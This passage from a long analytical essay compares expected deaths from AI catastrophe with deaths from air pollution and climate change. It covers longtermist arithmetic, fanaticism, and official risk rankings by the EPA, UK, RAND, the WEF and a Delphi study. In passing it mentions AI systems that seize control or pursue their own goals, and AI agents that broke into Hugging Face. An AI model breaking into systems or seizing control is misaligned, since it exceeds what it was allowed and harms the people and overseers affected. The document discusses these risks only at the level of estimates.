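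The full model gives much higher figures. In the main case, the risk of extinction over a decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

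Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. With the other values from the main case, this means a risk below roughly 0.3% over the decade. If the tournament's estimates were spread evenly up to 2100, the experts' 3% would be about 0.4% a decade, enough to justify some spending. The superforecasters' 0.38% would be about 0.05%, which would justify none. Disagreement about the probability matters as much here as in the comparison with pollution.

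Neither paper includes air pollution. Even if spending on AI safety is better than more consumption, spending on cleaner air might be better still.

### Ord's table

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* has probably the best-known list of such risks. He gives his own estimate of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. McAleese reports these figures from it:

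| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord gets his 1 in 10 estimate by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. He includes the effect of the serious effort he expects people to make to prevent such a catastrophe.

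The table ranks dangers by how likely they are to destroy humanity's long-term prospects, so a danger can kill hundreds of millions of people without ranking any higher. Air pollution has no row of its own. At the present rate it would kill 790 million people in a century, but humanity would recover, as it would from most wars and pandemics.

Most of the expected deaths from climate change are missing from Ord's table for the same reason. Even if every existential catastrophe killed everyone, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one would mean 8.2 million expected deaths, about one year's toll from air pollution. Bressler's projection of 83 million deaths from heat and cold by 2100 is ten times as many, although it assumes severe warming. The table rightly omits these deaths because Ord was estimating only the risk of existential catastrophe, but it becomes misleading when someone quotes it as a general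 ranking of harm.

Ord's estimate for AI can be converted into expected deaths only by assuming, again, that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Over 100 years, AI would match air pollution in expected deaths if the probability of catastrophe were 9.6%. Ord's figure is 10%, so the two would be almost level. He warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and an error that large would put AI well below or well above pollution.

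Some readers thought a factor of three was too confident. A researcher who writes as MichaelA argues in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain for dangers like these. He also found it unclear whether the AI row covers only systems that seize control or also systems that faithfully obey a tyrant. He was surprised by the 1 in 50 estimate for "other" human-made dangers, a category of five that includes nanotechnology. Ord must think at least some of the five are much riskier than climate change, but the table doesn't identify them.

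Ord has since said, in *The Precipice Revisited*, that the existential risk from climate change has fallen for two reasons. Emissions are no longer on the worst path researchers had considered, and the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The first change is a real reduction in danger that people brought about, while the second shows that the danger was smaller than it had seemed.

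He describes some changes in AI that lower the risk and others that raise it. His book had concentrated on systems trained to pursue goals against all opposition, whereas the language models that followed were not inherently agents and had learned a great deal about human values from text. But the largest companies in the world had begun racing one another to build them. That language models are not inherently agents is less reassuring now that developers routinely turn them into agents, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

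### Counting future generations

Counting the people who would have lived later, as longtermists do, makes the loss from extinction much greater but hardly changes the toll from pollution. The formula becomes

break-even probability = (D × T) / (N + F)

where F is the number of future lives that extinction would prevent.

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that F, the number of future lives, could be 10¹⁶ if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living an ordinary lifespan. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. He also gave far larger numbers for a future in which people settle other star systems.

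The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill based a general argument on numbers of this kind. They argued that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will probably be good, and that, other things equal, a future with more good lives is better. They concluded, as McAleese quotes, that "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". Their main estimate of F was 10²⁴, but they thought the argument would still hold with a much more restricted estimate of 10¹⁴.

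| Future lives counted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| 8.2 billion, as many as are alive today | 3.6% |
| 150 billion | 0.37% |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 170,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 17 million |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 1.7 quadrillion |

The third row is the most useful for the disagreement about AI. If 150 billion future lives count in full, even the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate puts extinction from AI above air pollution. Those lives equal a little over 1,100 years of births at today's rate of about 130 million a year, so the result doesn't require assuming space settlement or a billion more years on Earth.

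The same method can also include a small allowance for the future. When Jones added one future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending in his main case rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Discounting future lives would remove most of the effect of counting them. At a discount rate of 2% a year, all future births at today's rate would count as no more than 6.5 billion, however long humanity lasts. Longtermists therefore usually hold that a life should not count for less merely because it comes later.

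Other people deny that it is a loss if someone never exists. On this view, a person who is never conceived doesn't suffer or miss anything, unlike a child with asthma who suffers from dirty air. Shulman and Thornley say that many people think this way, and see it as a reason why democratic governments can't base policy on future generations. Ord replies that extinction could be especially bad for other reasons too, for example because it would betray everything that earlier generations built. Those reasons might justify extra effort, but they don't supply a number for F.

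If F is large, pollution's effect on the risk of extinction could also matter more than the deaths it causes. With 10¹⁶ lives to come, raising the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million means a billion fewer lives in expectation. If air pollution raised it that much, perhaps by making societies poorer and less able to cope with a crisis, this indirect effect would outweigh the 590 million deaths, but no one knows how to estimate it.

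### Fanaticism

If F is large enough, even a tiny chance of saving the future outweighs any ordinary benefit in expectation. Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or take a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing an extinction that would cost 10²⁴ lives. The second option saves a billion lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always recommends such long shots once the possible gain is big enough. The problem resembles Pascal's wager, but the numbers here are finite, so ruling out infinite losses doesn't solve it.

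One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The cutoff is hard to choose, and the result can depend on how people describe a danger. With a cutoff of one in a million, people could reduce a risk of one in 100,000 to zero by splitting it into 20 separate, equally likely scenarios.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Saving ten million people with a probability of 99.9% seems better than saving one million for certain, and saving a hundred million with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. Each swap cuts the chance of success by a thousandth and multiplies the number saved by ten. After about 14,000 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Anyone who would rather save the original million for certain must either reject one of the swaps, all of which look reasonable, or accept that a series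 of improvements can end in something worse. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, think fanaticism is the least bad option.

The objection to acting on tiny probabilities applies to only some arguments about AI. A 3% chance of extinction is not tiny, since people buy insurance against much less likely events. Someone who believes that figure, and takes the next thousand years into account, can put AI first without being a fanatic. The objection is much stronger against someone who tells a sceptic that even a one in a trillion chance would be enough to put AI first.

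The comparison also depends on who is acting. A $100 donation changes the chance of extinction by a tiny amount even if the danger is large, but a government programme might change it by a tenth of a percentage point.

Shulman and Thornley make a political version of the objection. A government that put overwhelming weight on future generations would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, even if the colonies lowered existential risk only very slightly. Voters wouldn't accept this. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the cheapest and most effective measures are worthwhile for people alive now.

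### Whether the future is that long

The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts the usual arguments that AI would seek power, also thinks that longtermists overestimate the expected size of the future. This objection would apply even if every future life counted in full.

To reach 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive for 10 million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of centuries that people survive, starting with this one, is

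(1 − r) / r

Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6. If the risk stayed at that level and every such catastrophe caused extinction, the expected future would be only five centuries, or about 65 billion births. The break-even probability for AI against pollution would then be about 0.8%, which is lower than 7% but far above 1 in 17 million. The superforecasters' estimate would again fall below the break-even probability.

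If humanity could remove this century's risk completely, the expected future in the model would grow from five centuries to six. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, it would grow from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century at any level of risk, because a higher risk means there is more to remove but a shorter future to protect. Thorstad concludes that people who are very pessimistic about the present danger can't simply claim that reducing it would also have astronomical value.

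He also objects to Bostrom's small reduction in risk. Having even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk below about 1 in 540,000 in every century. A reduction that sounds tiny would therefore require extraordinary safety for millions of centuries. The population also might not grow to the size the planet could support, since birth rates have fallen in much of the world.

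The usual reply is that the danger will not last. Ord thinks humanity is passing through a uniquely risky period of no more than a few centuries, after which it will either have learned to control its technology or be gone. McAleese suggests that a superintelligent AI with the right goals might be powerful enough to remove the remaining risks. If the risk then fell almost to zero and stayed there, surviving this century could be worth nearly all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives.

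Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for such a large and lasting fall. Longtermists can answer that they don't need to be confident of it, because even a 10% chance that Bostrom's future is open to us leaves 10¹⁵ expected lives and a break-even probability of about 1 in 1.7 million. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the ranking depend on the most optimistic theory about the future, even when that theory is probably false. People who dislike fanaticism will object to this answer for much the same reason.

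### Weitzman's theorem

Climate change can dominate a calculation in the same way. In 2009 Weitzman argued, in what he called the dismal theorem, that under certain conditions the expected loss from a danger has no upper limit, so people should be willing to give up almost anything to reduce it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each further degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but does three times as much damage. Each degree then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the previous one, so the total grows without limit. The typical outcome is almost no guide to the expected loss, because nearly all of that loss comes from warming that will probably never happen. Weitzman argued that limited climate data make it hard to rule out such a "fat tail", a chance of extreme outcomes that shrinks too slowly to offset the growing damage.

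William Nordhaus, the economist who developed the DICE model, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which the tail is fat enough and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If there is a worst possible loss, such as the death of everyone, the expected loss is finite. It may still be very large, but its size depends on the limit the economist chooses. The evidence on the tail has also improved. According to Ord, the IPCC now considers it 95% likely that doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than 5°C of warming, though the theorem concerns warming beyond that point.

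If neither loss has a limit, both dangers have infinite expected losses and the method can't rank one above the other. If the worst case for both is human extinction, the same present and future lives are at stake in each, so the ranking depends only on the probabilities. Ord's original figures would put AI ahead of climate change by 100 to 1. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for direct extinction from warming would raise the ratio to 10,000 to 1, if Ord's figure for AI were right and also referred to extinction.

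## How official and expert exercises rank the risks

Institutions often rank dangers by having a group of officials or specialists judge how serious each item on a list is. Few multiply each danger's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. The ranking depends on the group's evidence and on the design of the list and the scale.

### The EPA reviews its own priorities

For EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists spent a year comparing 31 environmental problems. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes the method. Separate groups considered cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as haze and damage to materials. The agency produced a ranking for each of the four and never combined them or decided that one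 kind of harm mattered more than another.

The staff had to "fill substantial gaps in available data by using their collective judgement", according to a passage quoted in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News.

Their judgements often differed from the public's, as measured by opinion polls, and from the agency's own spending:

| Problem | Staff's ranking | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
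| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |

The EPA's spending followed public concern more closely than it followed the staff's ranking. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later blamed this partly on the dozen or so environmental statutes the EPA worked under, whose different standards left it little freedom to move money from small risks to large ones. Morgenstern adds that homeowners near a waste dump are not impressed to hear that other sites are more dangerous.

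EPA staff assessed each danger with the controls in place in 1987, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already containing it. A low rank therefore did not mean that the EPA was wasting its effort. Similarly, a low ranking for xenobots would be a poor reason to release them from the laboratory.

The study also left out how easily each risk could be reduced, whether people accepted it voluntarily, and what benefits came from the activity that caused it. Morgenstern says that omitting the first factor made the project easier to manage and less threatening to participants, because the results would not translate directly into budgets. But according to LSU Law, people who wanted every environmental rule to undergo a cost-benefit analysis later used the report as a "cudgel".

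The EPA then asked its outside scientific advisers to review the work. In EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a committee of 39 put climate change, the loss of species and habitats, and damage to the ozone layer among the greatest dangers to ecosystems. According to EPA Journal (1991), the agency's head, William Reilly, used the report's release to start a national debate on whether such comparisons should set priorities.

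The 1987 ranking is badly out of date on climate. The staff rated global warming low for human health when the danger was still mostly in the future, but researchers now attribute hundreds of thousands of heat deaths a year to warming.

### How the list changes the ranking

Morgenstern explains that the EPA divided its 31 problems roughly by existing programme, though it could have divided them by pollutant or source. Pesticides appeared under three headings: residues on food, danger to the people who apply them, and other harm. A single heading for pesticides would have covered more damage than any of the three.

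Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more careful way to rank risks. The organisers first decide how to group the hazards and which features matter, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible outcome and how well scientists understand the hazard. They then describe every hazard in the same format. Participants rank the hazards on their own, discuss them in small groups, and rank them again. They also say how much weight each feature should get, and the organisers calculate a second ranking from those weights. If the two rankings differ, participants can work out why and change their minds.

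In 2001 the team reported a trial in which 218 risk managers ranked dangers to pupils at an invented school, including bus accidents and lightning. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent, and most participants were satisfied with the result. This suggests that the method captures what people think after reflection. But because everyone reads the same descriptions, the method can't show that they are right about a hazard for which nobody has good data.

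In a paper published the year before, Granger Morgan and colleagues had concluded that grouping hazards involves value judgements that can change the ranking. The death tolls for pollution show how. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates that air pollution causes 7.9 million deaths a year, more than the highest recent estimate for lead, 5.5 million. But if a ranking lists outdoor particles (4.9 million), household smoke (2.8 million) and ozone (470,000) separately, lead ranks above all three.

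Splitting AI into separate risks, such as AI-designed weapons, loss of control and mass unemployment, also makes it look smaller than a single entry would. Morgan and colleagues recommended categories that are logically consistent, fair, suited to the organisation's responsibilities, and few enough for people to think about. These criteria rule out some bad lists, but several good ones can remain, each ranking the risks differently.

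One check is to rank the hazards again after splitting or merging the categories that matter most. If AI stays above pollution under every reasonable grouping, the grouping does not explain its higher rank.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix, a grid that has likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Here is an invented example for dangers over the next ten years:

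| Likelihood | Up to 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1 to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

The grid looks sensible, but consider three hazards:

| Hazard | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 2,000 | 220 | High |
| B | 0.9% | 900,000 | 8,100 | Low |
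| C | 0.5% | 8.2 billion | 41 million | Medium |

The hazard labelled "low" has about 37 times as many expected deaths as the one labelled "high". Human extinction is rated only "medium", because eight billion deaths fall in the same top severity band as one million.

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that better boundaries can't completely solve this. If a "medium" cell is immediately to the left of a "high" one, a hazard just left of the boundary, near the top of its cell, is almost as severe as one just right of it, near the bottom, but considerably more likely. Its expected harm is therefore larger, although its label is lower. The same thing can happen wherever two cells with different labels share an edge. A designer can at least keep "high" cells from touching "low" ones, but the grid above does this and still ranks hazards A and B in the wrong order.

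Cox also showed that a matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss when the more severe hazards are less likely. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix rates a hazard "low" if both are below 0.5, "high" if both are above 0.5, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose also that the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is "medium", and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.065. One with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is "low", but its risk is 0.14. In this example, every "low" hazard is a larger risk than every "medium" one.

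Comparisons between pollution and AI catastrophe have much the same pattern, since pollution does harm every year, while an AI catastrophe would be much more severe but may never happen. A matrix is still a convenient way to record what people believe about each danger, but comparing the original estimates would be a safer way to rank them.

### The UK's register

The UK government uses a matrix of likelihood and impact in its National Risk Register, a public list of about 90 emergencies that could seriously disrupt the country. In the 2025 edition, each scale has five levels. The lowest likelihood level is below 0.2% and the highest is above 25%, measured over five years for most accidents and natural hazards. The highest level for deaths starts at just over 1,000, but officials also consider economic damage and other effects when they score impact.

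A severe pandemic, which officials have assumed could kill around 840,000 people in Britain, therefore gets the same score for deaths as a disaster that kills 1,100, and extinction would get that score too. The lowest likelihood score covers both a one-in-a-thousand danger and a one-in-a-billion danger.

The tournament experts estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. If the risk were spread evenly over that period, it would be about 0.2% over five years, on the boundary between the two lowest levels. The superforecasters' estimate would be about 0.025% over five years, well inside the lowest level.

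Officials score each hazard by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event that leaves out the most unlikely variations. This helps them decide how many hospital beds or generators the country might need, but it means the score excludes part of the tail risk, which is what people worried about existential catastrophe care about most.

The register mainly covers sudden emergencies. It includes an episode of unusually poor air quality, but not the everyday pollution to which the UK's health agency attributes between 29,000 and 43,000 deaths a year. A separate government document, published in July 2025, describes long-running problems such as climate change and the general risks of AI, but does not place them on the register's matrix. The matrix therefore does not show whether the government considers everyday air pollution or AI the worse risk.

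### RAND's separate assessments

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the US government to assess global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published an assessment for the Department of Homeland Security in October 2024. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and AI.

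The team, led by Henry Willis, who had earlier worked on the Carnegie Mellon method, described the possible consequences of each of the six hazards, the main sources of uncertainty and, where the evidence allowed, the likelihood. It did not give each hazard a single score, which would have hidden differences in the evidence. Geologists can use deposits from past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but there is no such record for AI.

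The team expected the risks from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI to rise over the next decade, and those from asteroids and volcanoes to stay about the same. It also treated AI partly as something that could worsen the other dangers, much as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do.

RAND's approach avoids false precision, but an official with one budget still has to weigh six deaths from a likely hazard against a small chance of six million. If the assessors don't make that judgement, someone else has to, perhaps without explaining how.

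### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* covers both pollution and AI. The forum surveyed more than 1,300 leaders and experts in August and September 2025. It asked them to rate the likely severity of 33 risks on a scale from 1 to 7, then ranked the risks by their average scores. About 1,100 people rated at least one risk.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
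|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Pollution | 9 | 10 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 33 | 25 |

"Frontier technologies" include biotechnology, quantum computing and deliberate changes to the climate, so this is the closest entry to xenobots. It ranked last over two years, but respondents were judging the whole category, and probably few of them were thinking about xenobots.

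AI's jump from 30th to 5th was the largest rise of any risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may have ranked low in the two-year ranking because respondents thought the danger was still fairly distant, or because they counted it under other headings, such as misinformation (second) or armed conflict involving states (fifth). If the second explanation is right, AI's low rank is partly a result of how the forum divided its list.

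Pollution has a similar problem. Its entry covers deaths and damage to ecosystems, but the forum also mentions pollution in its definition of "decline in health and well-being", which ranked only 31st over two years. Someone who thought of dirty air mainly as a cause of illness could have counted it under either heading. The forum gives climate change no entry of its own and treats it as a force behind several risks.

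A different question reversed the short-term order of AI and pollution. When respondents had to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% chose AI, putting it 8th, and 1% chose pollution, putting it 24th. An advocate could therefore cite the same survey to show that AI ranks far above pollution or far below it. The two results are largely compatible, because pollution does great damage every year without producing a sudden crisis.

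Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. The two-year averages all fell between about 2.5 and 5.5, so a small change in score could move a risk several places. Pollution slips from 9th to 10th over the longer period, but respondents expected most risks to get worse, and a risk that is getting worse can still drop in the ranking if others are getting worse faster.

Perceived severity shows what influential people worry about, which may help predict what they will discuss and fund, but it does not measure how much harm each risk does. In one year, pollution fell from 6th to 9th in the two-year ranking and its severity score dropped, while trade conflict rose to first place, even though dirty air was still killing millions of people. Respondents also had no common unit for severity, so a score of 6 could mean a million deaths to one person and a deep recession to another.

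The choice of respondents also affects the ranking. Of those surveyed, 38% worked in business and 56% lived in Europe or North America. Only 7% lived in southern Asia, where air pollution is among the worst in the world. The survey also predates the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives probabilities as well as ranks, but only for AI-related risks. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025.

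The researchers divided the risks from AI into 24 types. For each type they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and then assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance (16.9 to 26.4%) of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. The range shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not how far the whole group might be from the truth. Eighteen of the 24 risks averaged 10% or more.

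Those figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 3% chance of extinction by 2100, because "catastrophic" here starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Air pollution kills a million people about every seven weeks. The study doesn't estimate how far beyond a million deaths an AI catastrophe would go, so it can't show whether AI is more dangerous than air pollution.

With pragmatic measures, the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for AI that pursues its own goals. It was also 12% for environmental harm, which the study defines as damage from developing and running AI, such as through data centres' energy use. The largest falls were 8 to 10 points, and environmental harm was not among them, so its chance without the measures was probably below about 20%.

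It would be surprising if AI's electricity use were more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 than AI that pursues its own goals. But different people judged the two risks. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any of the 24 risks, while 125 claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals. The environmental specialists may have been more pessimistic, or may have had a different kind of catastrophe in mind.

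The study's definition of a catastrophe covers very different kinds of harm. If the IEA is right that doubling data centres' carbon dioxide emissions would bring them to 350 million tonnes a year, they now emit roughly 175 million. At the EPA's $190 per tonne, five years of emissions at that rate would do about $166 billion of damage, which is above the study's financial threshold. At Bressler's rate, they would cause about 200,000 deaths by 2100, well below a million. They would fall far short of the study's threshold for environmental damage, which is devastation across a continent. Experts could therefore consider a catastrophe almost certain or almost impossible, depending on whether they thought about money or ecosystems. Even those who thought about money would have to count losses that mostly occur after 2030.

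The researchers accept that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also has no category for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which fall between "severe" and "catastrophic". The team had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after finding that some existing damage already exceeded it.

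They also warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line, which they chose as a reference point, not an objective threshold. Yet they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks, citing dam safety guidelines. Engineers can check their estimates against records of dam failures, whereas these percentages are the average beliefs of AI specialists. The researchers note that such specialists may be more worried than other experts, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

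The categories also overlap, so adding their probabilities could count the same disaster twice. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as a dangerous capability or as a weapons risk. The researchers caution that 18 risks above 10% do not imply that at least one catastrophe is likely, because the same event could account for several of them.

The study did not assess which measures would work or what they would cost. Its ranking therefore does not show whether a risk near the top is almost impossible to reduce or one near the bottom is cheap to remove.

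## Whether harms so different can be ranked fairly

People who rank risks usually assume that very different harms can be ranked fairly on one list. Some critics think that no scale, however well designed, would make the ranking fair.

### What a total leaves out

In 1992 the law professor Donald Hornstein criticised the kind of ranking the EPA had adopted. He argued that counting expected deaths leaves out things people reasonably care about, including who bears a danger and whether they agreed to it. Suppose one hazard kills 100 of the 1,000 workers at a scrapyard, and another kills 100 people in a country of 100 million. The totals are equal, but a scrap worker's risk is one in ten and a citizen's is one in a million.

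In her 1991 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that people who take dangerous work because they have no alternative have not freely consented to the danger. She was answering defenders of dangerous industries in poor countries, who often say that a dangerous job is better than none. Many e-waste recyclers have no alternative, and the children who live beside the workshops did not choose to be exposed.

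Giving more weight to deaths in poorer countries hardly affects the comparison between air pollution and extinction, because those countries have about 85% of the world's people and 90% of pollution's victims. If each death there counted double, the average pollution death would count as 1.90 and the average extinction death as 1.85, and the break-even probability would rise from 7.2% to 7.4%. Even if only deaths in poorer countries counted, it would be 7.7%. Weights matter more for small groups at high risk, such as people who burn cables, whose risk doesn't show up in national averages.

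The objection also applies to AI. Extinction would kill everyone, but the profits from building AI go to relatively few people. A scrap worker in Accra would face the same danger as those people and perhaps receive little of the gain.

The best reply is to publish more than the total, such as the highest risk that any group bears and whether its members chose it. That would not fully satisfy Hornstein, who thought ranking dangers by size distracts people from asking why those dangers exist. In *Lessons from federal pesticide regulation on the paradigms and politics* (1993), he proposed a "cause-oriented approach", which would change the incentives behind the harm. But a regulator with several causes to tackle still has to choose where to start, and the size of the harm is one good basis for that choice.

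### Harm that someone must put right

If a factory poisons a village well and makes five people ill, its owner owes the villagers clean water and compensation because he harmed them. That duty remains even if traffic injures more people and the villagers' illness ranks low. Much of the harm from pollution and e-waste is of this kind, since some people profit from activities that make others ill.

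The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres accuse people trying to build AI with general human abilities of evading such duties. They argue that the movement uses the language of safety to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. A company that answered a complaint about a biased system by talking about extinction would be making the same excuse as the factory owner.

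Society can usually provide both redress and precaution, because different people owe them. The wrongdoer owes redress to the victims, while anyone able to prevent a catastrophe may have a duty to help. Fitting pollution controls to the turbines in Southaven would cost their owner money but needn't take anything from research on AI safety. The two duties compete when one government has to pay for both, for example because the operators of a contaminated scrapyard have disappeared. The victims then have a claim that doesn't depend on how many of them there are, but it can't be absolute. Few people would want a government to spend its whole health budget on compensation during an epidemic.

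Redress for pollution is also hard, since nobody can tell which deaths it caused. With a relative risk of 1.25, pollution accounts for 25 of every 125 deaths. A court that asked whether pollution "more likely than not" caused each death would reject all 125 claims, because the chance that it caused any given death is only 20%. The families would win only if the relative risk were above 2. Paying every family 20% of full compensation would make the polluter pay the right total. This would require the same statistics as ranking pollution against other harms, but the harms would not have to be ranked.

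This objection does not always favour harms that have already happened, either. Someone who fires a gun over a crowd wrongs people even if he hits no one, and a company that exposes everyone to a real chance of extinction may wrong them in much the same way. The company could not compensate anyone after an extinction, so it would have to meet any duty to them beforehand. Whether the chance is real enough to create such a duty depends on disputed estimates.

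### Risk and uncertainty

Another objection is that a measured death toll and a guess about AI are different kinds of knowledge. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies the distinction to regulation:

- Under risk, people can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as in roulette.
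- Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the probabilities.
- Under ignorance, they can't even list the outcomes.

In an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could, if pressed, state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it would be odd to act on the number. If estimates of extinction from AI are like that, multiplying them by the world's eight billion people doesn't produce a figure that can be meaningfully compared with the toll from pollution.

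The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. He thought we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. An observer could infer probabilities from those choices, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know how dangerous the cars are.

Uncertainty often has limits, however, and people can sometimes rank two harms without settling on an exact probability. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both below the break-even point, so anyone sure that the true figure lies between these estimates can rank pollution first by expected deaths. A range from 0.12% to 20% would not settle the order, because it extends above the break-even point.

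As with Halstead's figure for climate change, very low estimates are sensitive to mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. If one such argument in 1,000 is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed is also one in 1,000, the overall chance is about one in a million. That figure is still uncertain, because the chance of a flaw is itself a guess.

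### Precautionary rules

A precautionary rule is meant to guide decisions when the probabilities are unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which environmentalists adopted at a 1998 meeting, goes further and places the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity. A government following the Rio version may regulate AI before anyone has proved it dangerous, while the Wingspread version would require developers to show that it is safe.

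Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle but argues that strong versions give no guidance, because regulation also creates dangers. Banning a technology might prevent an accident but also delay a medicine, so a rule against any possible harm would forbid both allowing the technology and banning it.

Sunstein (2006) later defended a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommending precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, politicians put off measures that cost money now and help much later, and the probabilities may be unknown. For harm that can't be undone, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, suggests paying for an "option" to prevent it later. One way would be to keep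 a new organism confined while researchers study it.

The simplest rule for avoiding the worst case is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin only when three conditions hold:

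1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The people choosing care little about the extra gains they would give up.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that hardly anyone could accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic.

A ban on making mirror bacteria fits these conditions well, since nobody has made one and most people would lose little without them. Halting the development of more capable AI fits them less well. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A halt is easier to defend for someone who thinks developers could get most of those gains from safer, more limited systems.

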